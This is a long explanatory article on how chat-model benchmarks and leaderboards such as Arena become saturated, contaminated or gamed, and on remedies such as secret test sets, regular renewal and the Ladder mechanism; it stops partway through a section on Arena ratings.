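# Evaluating chat models: how tests are gamed and how to make them more meaningful

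## What makes a chat evaluation meaningful, and what makes it easy to game?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on such models. A chat evaluation is a procedure for scoring how well a model handles conversation, usually to compare it with other models. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Developers publish benchmark scores in their release announcements, and customers, journalists and officials use them to judge which model is better.

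Whether the scores deserve that trust depends on their validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A score of 90% on school arithmetic is good evidence about a model's arithmetic but fairly weak evidence about whether it can help a worried parent. Much of the trouble with chat evaluations comes from drawing conclusions the test doesn't support, and some comes from developers who target the score itself.

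### Why conversation is hard to score

An arithmetic item has one right answer. Most requests to a chat model have several. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a public log of real conversations with chat models, and had the OpenAI model GPT-4o sort them. It put 26,070 of them, about 70%, among the requests with more than one valid answer, and 8,817 among those with only one. For 50 open-ended requests the researchers then showed people pairs of answers, with 25 raters for each pair, and asked which was better. The raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes spread almost evenly over the options. (The paper is better known for claiming that different models answer such requests in much the same way. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute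 the evidence for that, which is a separate matter from the counts.)

Raters disagree partly over layout and taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) also traces disagreement to refusals, where raters differ over whether and how a model should decline a request, and to users' different backgrounds and goals. For example, a nurse and a new parent can need different answers to the same question about a fever.

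The range of tasks is wide too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million messages sent to ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, while computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. A later work with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), reports a similar mix in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The mix differs between products. Chatterji and colleagues cite a figure of 33% for programming in work-related conversations with Claude. They also found that in about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to change a text they supply. Nobody can store the right answer to these requests in advance, because it depends on the text, its readers and what the writer wants from them.

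Finally, grading only one reply misses problems that appear later in a conversation. A reply can read well but rest on a misunderstanding that only becomes clear by the third message, or the model can lose track of a condition the user set at the start.

### One request, three scores

Evaluators score chat with an answer key, human preferences, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange that shows how these methods differ. It starts with a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, about what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. The right option is that the money supply increases. The replies come from LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training for conversation, and Vicuna-13B,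 the same model after further training on conversations.

Both get it right, one by repeating the lettered option and the other in a sentence. With an answer key, a program compares each reply with the stored option, and both models earn the point. (A stricter program, one that looks only for the letter, would fail a correct reply for its format.)

Then the user asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. This question has no answer key. LLaMA gives three variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna writes a few lines each on interest rates, inflation and employment. An evaluator can score the replies by human preference by asking a person to vote between them without knowing which model wrote which. Few people would vote for LLaMA here. The public site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects such votes on a large scale. It calls each comparison a battle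 and uses a statistical model to rank the models from the results.

Zheng and colleagues gave the exchange to an LLM judge, GPT-4, which preferred Vicuna's reply and called it "relevant and accurate". The reply was relevant, but it contained a clear mistake. Vicuna wrote that when the Federal Reserve drives up demand for bonds, rates on mortgages and car loans may go up. Higher demand raises bond prices, which pushes interest rates down, and that is usually why a central bank buys bonds. The judge picked the better reply but missed the bad economics, as a hurried human voter easily could. An answer key would have caught the error if the question had been about interest rates, but it could not have shown which model gave the more useful examples.

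Each new evaluation method addressed a weakness in earlier ones. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU covered more than earlier tests of narrow language skills and needed no human marker. But in 2023, Zheng and colleagues observed that people strongly preferred models with conversational training to the base models they were built on, while MMLU scores hardly distinguished them. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, added follow-up requests, with 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. In one, the model has to write a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. AlpacaEval, from the same year, aimed to avoid the cost and slowness of human rating. A judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the benchmark reports how often the new model wins. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes a very simple judge from the related AlpacaFarm project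 that only has to name the better answer, without an explanation. Chatbot Arena replaced fixed questions with users' own and gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month.

### Four things that go wrong

When people call a benchmark broken they may mean any of four things, and what cures one often leaves the others alone.

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also requires that scores be near the benchmark's ceiling, and calls it stagnation when the top models bunch together lower down. For example, a test might contain 200 rude emails to make polite, and the five best models might each succeed on 197 to 199 without cheating. Perhaps the models really can do this now, in which case the test has served its purpose, but it doesn't help someone choose among the five.

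Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Suppose the bond question and its answer are on a revision website that a developer collects along with the rest of the web. The model answers the question from memory, but struggles when a user asks what happens if the Federal Reserve sells bonds. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

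Gaming is raising a score by means that do not improve what the score is meant to measure. Zheng and colleagues took 23 replies that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original, so that five points became ten. Two of the models they tested as judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. A developer who trained a model to pad its lists would have raised its scores from two of these three 2023 judges, but users would have received longer replies with no more information.

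A test can be fresh, honest and able to separate models and still have poor validity, meaning that its score does not support the conclusion drawn from it. In the first half of the bond exchange, for example, both models answered correctly, but the next message showed that they were not equally good assistants. Keeping the question secret would not have prevented someone from wrongly concluding that they were.

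These failures overlap. A developer who deliberately trains on leaked test items is both contaminating and gaming the test, and enough leakage can push every model's score to the maximum. Identifying which failure is present still matters, because fixing one may leave another in place. Harder questions, for example, can separate the models' scores again but still measure the wrong thing.

### Goodhart's law

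The general principle behind gaming comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. In the 1970s central banks targeted monetary measures that had moved with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) attributes the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

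Longer chat answers are often better, up to a point, because they contain more. A judge who relies on length will therefore do tolerably well as long as nobody is trying to please that judge. Once a developer trains for the judge's approval, the easiest way to score higher may be to add length without content, and length would then stop predicting quality. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart, where optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the correlation held.

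How bad this gets depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, and that harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are not so rare. Superfluous headings would be an example of the weak form, and flattery that wins a vote by encouraging someone in a bad decision would be an example of the strong form.

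Goodhart's law explains gaming well but contamination only in part. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists training on data that includes the test items, selective reporting and tuning to the raters' tastes as ways in which a benchmark under optimisation loses its link with ability. That seems right when somebody is trying to raise the score, but test items can also get into training data by accident through a web crawl. Saturation is also a mixed case. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation against a fixed target pushes scores closer together, but their data cannot establish the cause, and the scores would look much the same on a leaderboard if models had really mastered the test. The law explains little about poor validity, because it describes good measures that become bad, and a test that never covered what users do was never a good measure of a chat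 model.

### Does the test cover what users do?

That coverage is called content validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether a test covers the full scope of what it is meant to measure or "only an easily measurable subset". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that checking coverage first requires turning a loose idea such as "helpful" into an explicit definition with observable signs, and that machine-learning researchers tend to skip this step and go straight to building the test. A written definition also lets outsiders join the argument, because a patient can object to a definition of helpful medical advice much more easily than to scoring code.

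*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) checked coverage for one subject by comparing about 6,000 climate questions that people had put to chat models with about 3,000 questions from the ClimaQA benchmark. A language model labelled both sets by topic, purpose and expected form of answer. Fact lookup made up as much as 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 percentage points more than among real users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users also often asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covered because it focused on atmospheric science. ClimaQA may be a good test of graduate-level climate science, but its score shouldn't be read as a measure of how well a model answers the public.

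### Does the score forecast how users fare?

Predictive validity is harder to establish, because someone has to observe users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario as if it had happened at home, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

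When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming conditions. The models' scores on 236 matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, were largely uncorrelated with users' results across scenarios. A model could score above 80% on the matching questions while its users scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario.

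The transcripts suggest why. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. These models were from 2024. A current model that asked better questions might close much of the gap, but MedQA scores wouldn't show which model that was.

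Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a milder version of the same thing in *ChatBench*. They gave people 396 MMLU questions to answer in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. On their own, the models differed in accuracy by 25 percentage points. With users, the gap fell to 9 points, or to 5 when people had first tried the question themselves. People phrased questions less completely than the benchmark does, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, and they sometimes caught Llama's errors.

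A model's test score can fail to match its performance in the public chat product even when the test involves no human. Evaluators mostly reach a model through its API, the interface for programmers, while the public uses the chat product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts both ways to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API, and for ChatGPT the difference was comparable to the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Companies do not disclose exactly which version answers in the product, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models, but people using the product get the lower average accuracy either way.

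### How often benchmark makers check

Andrew Bean, the lead author of the medical trial, also led *Measuring what Matters*, a review of how carefully researchers build language-model benchmarks. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 522 with a keyword search and a small language model, then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each article, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its task and scoring rule, and what its makers claimed based on the results.

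| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used a complete real-world task | under 10% |
| Scored at least partly by exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Scored at least partly with an LLM judge | 17.1% |
| Scored at least partly with human ratings | 13.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
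| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned something whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. The low figure for statistics matters to anyone who reads leaderboards, because without an estimate of uncertainty they can't tell whether a two-point lead is noise. The heavy use of exact matching seems poorly suited to requests like those in WildChat, about 70% of which had more than one valid answer, although many of the 445 benchmarks were never meant to test chat.

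The percentages are approximate, because agreement was moderate when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, some of which matter a good deal for chat. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for grade-school maths, though they suspect that contamination has helped raise scores over the years. They have reservations about treating the same score as a measure of logical reasoning.

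## Why do fixed tests wear out, and do secret or fresh questions help?

A fixed test loses value when the best models' scores bunch together, or when its questions, or lessons learned from them, get into the models. Benchmark makers have responded by keeping questions secret or replacing them regularly. Both help against leaks, but there is little evidence that either keeps the best models' scores apart for long.

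### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models score close together near the ceiling, and stagnant when they score close together lower down. A stagnant benchmark can start to separate models again. For example, five models might all score around 60% on a test of long conversations until someone finds a better way to train for them.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce:

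S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if the benchmark had used a different sample of questions:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ), with m = √n

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when S is 0.7 or more and "very high" when it is 0.9 or more.

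The usual formula would use n, the number of test items, but Akhtar and colleagues use m, the square root of n. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using n would make the largest look unsaturated almost regardless of the scores. Using m treats a 1,000-item test as if it had about 32 items.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. The standard error is 7.2 points, so R is 0.28 and S is about 0.93. If the scores are instead 70% and 55%, the standard error is 12 points, R is 1.25 and S is about 0.21. The last column below shows the results with the ordinary formula.

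| Best and fifth scores, 1,000 items | S with m = √n | S with m = n |
|---|---|---|
| 92% and 90% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 70% and 55% | 0.21 | below 0.001 |

So the same pair of scores can count as very high or low saturation, depending on a choice that has no single right answer. When Akhtar and colleagues checked this on their own data, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index seems decent for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are, but poor for judging whether a particular benchmark is worn out.

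It also doesn't measure the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the top model's score instead, so S is high whether five models are bunched at 40% or at 98%. A reader still has to look at the scores to tell saturation from stagnation.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards, drawn from major developers' reports and widely cited papers. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, giving a saturation score (S) of 0.92. S was only 0.22 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points. The leaderboards mostly cover models from about 2025, so more of the 60 have probably saturated since.

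Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is fairly small, and the trend across age groups was not statistically significant, but age was a factor in a regression that included all the properties. Popularity, measured by citations, had no significant link with saturation after controlling for age.

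The correlation with test size is partly arithmetic, because test size is part of the index, S. If the scores stay at 92% and 90% but the test grows from 1,000 items to 10,000, S falls from 0.93 to 0.78 without any change in the models. More questions do make small differences easier to detect, but the correlation is weak evidence that large tests stay useful for longer.

Benchmarks written by experts seemed to hold up better than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that age may explain some of the difference. Open-ended formats, where the model writes its own answer, showed no advantage over multiple choice and other closed formats. This second comparison is more reliable because the two groups were similar in age and size, with 31 benchmarks in one and 28 in the other.

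The study's most striking claim is that private test sets don't prevent saturation, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether secrecy helps. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random will all be unsaturated about one time in sixteen. So on a simple count, even if none of the private tests had been saturated, the result would not have met the usual 5% standard for significance. Secrecy is also mainly a defence against leaks, so a private test can still saturate because models have learned to do the task.

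Another limit, which matters for chat in particular, is that Akhtar and colleagues' results are mostly about exams. Their index assumes that a score is an average over a fixed set of items, like the percentage of correct answers. Ratings built from votes and scores given by LLM judges have other sources of noise, such as which opponents a model faced or how consistent the judge is. Akhtar and colleagues say that such scores need their own error estimates.

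### How test questions get into models

The simplest way for a fixed test to wear out is for its questions to get into a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens: a web crawl picks up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, or someone adds benchmark-like questions to the examples used for later training. A developer can also include test items on purpose.

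*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much training on benchmark questions raises scores. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of each of six entire benchmarks. The first averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the second averaged 53.3%. On two of the six, the contaminated model also beat a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, but that version had a higher average across all six, at 61.2%.

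Developers usually try to remove copies of test items by searching for shared strings of words, but this misses paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for paraphrases in the data used to train Olmo 3, one of the few capable models with public training data. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. They used a program to find the passages closest in meaning to each test item, then asked an LLM judge whether solving one would be enough to solve the other.

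They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in a test set of CodeForces programming contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Published filtering methods, including ones described by OpenAI and Anthropic, each caught at most 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found about half of the test set for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, copied word for word in Olmo's training data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

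The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain a function that does this, so a model trained on such code may simply have learned Python.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much training on paraphrased questions raises scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark built around short stories. They wrote four reworked versions of each question in one half of the benchmark, mixed these into 10,000 ordinary training examples, and tested three models on the other half. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher on that unseen half than models trained on clean data, so training on paraphrases of some questions helped with different questions from the same benchmark. Olmo 3's score on a separate detective-story benchmark hardly moved. This suggests that it had learned how to do MuSR rather than how to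 reason about stories in general, but its score on the second benchmark was close to random guessing, so an improvement would have been hard to see.

The experiment has other weak points. The researchers call the amount of duplication realistic, but they estimated it from MBPP, where duplicates are common, and applied it to MuSR, where they had found none in Olmo's data. In a separate experiment, paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped and sometimes hurt. Paraphrased MBPP exercises raised the score on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like useful learning. The effect is real in some cases, but it doesn't justify subtracting ten points from every benchmark score.

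A model can also gain from practising the type of task, without seeing anything close to a test item. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called train-before-test, in which evaluators give every model the same practice on the task before scoring it, so that models that had already practised lose their head start. Suitable practice material can be hard to find. AIME, a maths competition widely used as a benchmark, has no official training set, and MMLU's focuses on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The paper proposes a version that needs no separate training set.

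Leaked test questions don't always change which model ranks first. If every developer trains on the same web pages, every model may gain a similar amount. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) makes this point in its survey of earlier research, but adds that the same overlap can affect models differently. Leaks may mislead someone using a leaderboard to choose between two models less than someone using it to judge whether a model is good enough for a job.

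### Overfitting a test nobody has seen

Suppose that a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 70% of all possible questions right. An outside organisation tests them on 100 secret questions and reports only the total scores. Through luck alone, most scores will fall between 61% and 79%, and the best of the 20 will typically be 78% or 79%. The developer releases that version and announces its score. On 100 new questions, its score would drop back to about 70%, even though none of the original questions leaked. This example assumes that the versions make independent mistakes. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller. The same thing can happen when a developer tests unreleased versions of a model on Arena.

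*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how far this can go when the questions are public and only the answers are secret, as is often the case in contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. If a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, a contestant can submit 200 answer sheets filled in at random and keep those that score above 50%. About 92 sheets will qualify, with an average score of 54%. The contestant then answers each question by majority vote among the kept sheets. This final sheet should score about 80%, even though the contestant hasn't read any of the questions, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers and the vote combines that information.

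A team can do something similar without intending to, though more slowly, by keeping changes that raise its score and dropping those that lower it. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) raised this concern about ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Its private test had only 100 tasks, unchanged since 2019, and the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them. They proposed using one hidden set for the running leaderboard and another for the final result, and adopted this for the next version.

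A small 2025 contest for AI agents, software that carries out tasks in several steps, is a possible example. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that several entries tied for the top public score of 72.73%. Some teams had added rules to suppress the particular errors that lost them points on the public scenarios, and these rules appear to have hurt their results on the hidden ones. Another entry scored only 45.45% on the public scenarios but 63.64% on the hidden ones. All these scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were very few scenarios. The gap between that entry's two scores could then be just two scenarios, and may be luck.

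### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that reveals less. It shows a team's new score only when that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

Suppose the margin is 2 points, and the leaderboard also rounds scores to the nearest 2. A team's first model gets 70.3%, and the leaderboard shows 70. The second gets 71.5% and the third 68.1%, but the leaderboard still shows 70. The fourth gets 74.4%, and the leaderboard shows 74. The team doesn't learn that its second model did better than its third, so it can't build on a difference that was probably luck. The random answer sheets mostly stop working too, because each time one raises the displayed score, the next is less likely to beat that score by the required margin.

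The Ladder limits how far the displayed score can be from the true score of the team's best model. With n hidden answers and k submissions, this error is at most a multiple of (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the team uses. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack creates an error that grows like √(k/n). If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, √(k/n) becomes ten times larger, while (log k / n)^(1/3) becomes only about 1.26 times larger. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n).

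The guarantee is loose for tests of the usual size. With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, the second expression is about 17 percentage points before multiplying by the constant. The errors should be far smaller in practice, but a benchmark maker can't use the theorem to show that a two-point lead is real.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They reran a real Kaggle contest with it, using 1,785 submissions, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't hinder honest teams. They suggest that overfitting is often milder than it could be in theory because people who only check whether their latest model is clearly better are already following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

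*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on the Ladder that still causes severe overfitting when the test is small, because each new best score shown reveals too much about the test items. It proposes showing an estimate from a random resampling of the test items instead. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness in a different way and proves a better error bound, which shrinks like 1/n^0.4 rather than the original's 1/n^(1/3).

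The Ladder only works if one organisation does all the scoring, because developers can run a public benchmark on their own computers as often as they like. Customers also want the score of every released model, but the Ladder withholds the scores of those that are no better than the last. It therefore suits the development stage, with a separate hidden test set for the published result.

### What secret questions can do

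Secret questions let a benchmark maker check for leaks by publishing some questions, keeping similar ones private, and comparing each model's scores on the two sets. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, cites the well-known example of GSM1k, a privately written counterpart to a public arithmetic benchmark. Several families of models did up to 13% worse on GSM1k than on the public version. NitiBench+ itself has a public part, a secret part for its leaderboard, and a reserve of 672 items to replace the secret part if it leaks. Across 13 models, scores on the public and secret parts differed by at most 0.16 points.

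*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, also found close agreement between public and private scores. Their correlation was about 0.97 across 47 models and settings, and no model did suspiciously well on the public part. Both benchmarks are new, so models have had little chance to train on them. The agreement shows that the public and private parts are equally hard, so a gap that appears later could be a sign that models have trained on the public questions.

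Comparisons between old and new benchmarks are harder to interpret. *LiveClin* (2026), which builds exam questions from recent medical case reports, found that models did much worse on new cases than on older datasets that may have leaked. Contamination could explain the gap, but the new cases might also be harder, since they come from a different dataset with a different format.

Secret tests can still leak, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers. The organisers of ARC-AGI accept this risk for one of their two hidden sets, which they therefore call semi-private, and do not use the other to test commercial models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that restricted questions can reach training data indirectly, for example when one model learns from another's answers.

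A private test can also become familiar without leaking, if the public questions resemble it closely enough. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they think this has happened to ARC-AGI. Their software gives the model each puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning the benchmark or any colours. Yet while working on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the ARC website uses for those numbers. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, all of which could have been public, since the organisers publish training tasks. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the overfitting is intentional or how much it helps.

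Keeping a test secret doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market in which developers improve their models to do well on 13 benchmarks while consumers have their own needs. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and consumer satisfaction more for some benchmarks than for others. One benchmark meant to measure medical reasoning mostly rewarded general reasoning ability. The sizes of the effects depend on the simulation's assumptions.

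### What regular renewal can do

Instead of hiding questions, test makers can replace them before models can learn them. *LiveBench* (2024) takes its questions from recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles. Each question has an objectively correct answer, so the benchmark needs no LLM judge. According to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), about one-sixth of the questions change every month, which replaces the whole test in about six months.

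This is a good defence against memorised answers, at least for the newest questions, but it hasn't kept the best models' scores apart. When LiveBench came out, no model scored above 70%. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues used, the top five were around 79% and within 1.09 points of each other, for an S of 0.99. The result doesn't depend much on their unusual formula, since the ordinary one would still give an S of about 0.70. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnation because, at 79%, the models may not have reached the ceiling. New questions of the same kind and difficulty will tend to produce the same bunching. LiveBench's makers also planned to add harder tasks over time, which seems to be the part of the design that could separate models again.

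Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare scores over time. If a model scored 75% in January and its successor scores 78% in July, the successor may be better or the July questions may be easier. Evaluators can fix this by running the older model on the new questions too, but that costs money and becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the model.

### New prompts of a familiar kind

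Arena keeps getting new questions because its users type whatever they like. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked at 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were new. A prompt counted as a repeat if a program that compares texts by meaning gave it a similarity score of at least 0.7 with any prompt from an earlier day. Many repeats were greetings, and others were popular trick questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry". Less than 1% of prompts appeared in common benchmarks.

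*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), written partly by people at Cohere, a company with models on Arena, examined repeated prompts from a developer's point of view. In 197,217 single-message conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-identical ones. These figures are compatible with Arena's, because they measure repeats from one month to the next and are based on a much stricter threshold for similarity.

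Most prompts on Arena are new, but that may not matter very much, because new prompts can closely resemble old ones. After one user asks how many r's are in "strawberry", another may ask how many s's are in "Mississippi", and a request for a polite email to get out of a wedding may be followed by one for a baby shower. A developer who has last month's prompts knows roughly what this month's will look like and can train for them.

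*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy got the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of it. The paper then tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts selected from Arena. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
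|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and don't carry over to broader ability. The evidence supports the first claim well, at least for small models, but the second relies on MMLU, whose scores hardly reflected the benefits of conversational training in 2023. Training on real people's requests is also a sensible way for a model to learn to answer real people. Testing the models on real conversations from outside Arena would have been a fairer check.

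Spiesberger and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own work. If developers can train models on every common kind of task, it may not matter to users that the models struggle with unfamiliar ones. How well this objection applies to chat depends on how closely the test's prompts match what people ask elsewhere. Arena's users lean towards software developers, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that a released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The mix also changes over time, with Russian prompts rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model trained to suit Arena's prompts will serve people who ask similar things, but its rating is much weaker evidence of how well it will serve a literature student.

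## How do human votes become a ranking, and how firm is it?

Arena turns millions of votes on pairs of answers into one rating per model. The ratings separate strong models from weak ones well, but a gap of a few points near the top means little. They also reflect the tastes of Arena's users, who choose to take part and may not resemble the public.

### From a vote to a rating

Suppose a user asks Arena how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The user votes for one answer or calls it a tie, and only then sees which models wrote the answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. Arena picks a new pair after each vote, even within the same chat.

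The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A program then looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Arena switched to this method in December 2023, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023) by LMSYS, the research group that founded Arena. Before that it used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. A released model mostly stays the same, so it makes sense to use all its votes at once.

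The formula doesn't allow for ties. Arena therefore counts each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each model (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* proposes giving ties their own probability, which fits the votes better.

The Bradley–Terry model can also compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A beats C twice as often as it loses, and C beats B twice as often as it loses, the formula implies that A will beat B four times as often as it loses. Arena depends heavily on these indirect comparisons. Its November 2026 text ranking has 427 models, which make 90,951 possible pairs, so its 9.2 million votes average only about 100 per pair. Many pairs were never matched because the older model was withdrawn before the newer one was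 added.

This method is convenient, but it assumes that one number can describe a model. If model A writes better letters and model B writes better code, their ratings depend on how many users ask for letters and how many ask for code.

### What a 26-point lead means

Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

rating = 1,000 + (400 / ln 10) × θ + shift

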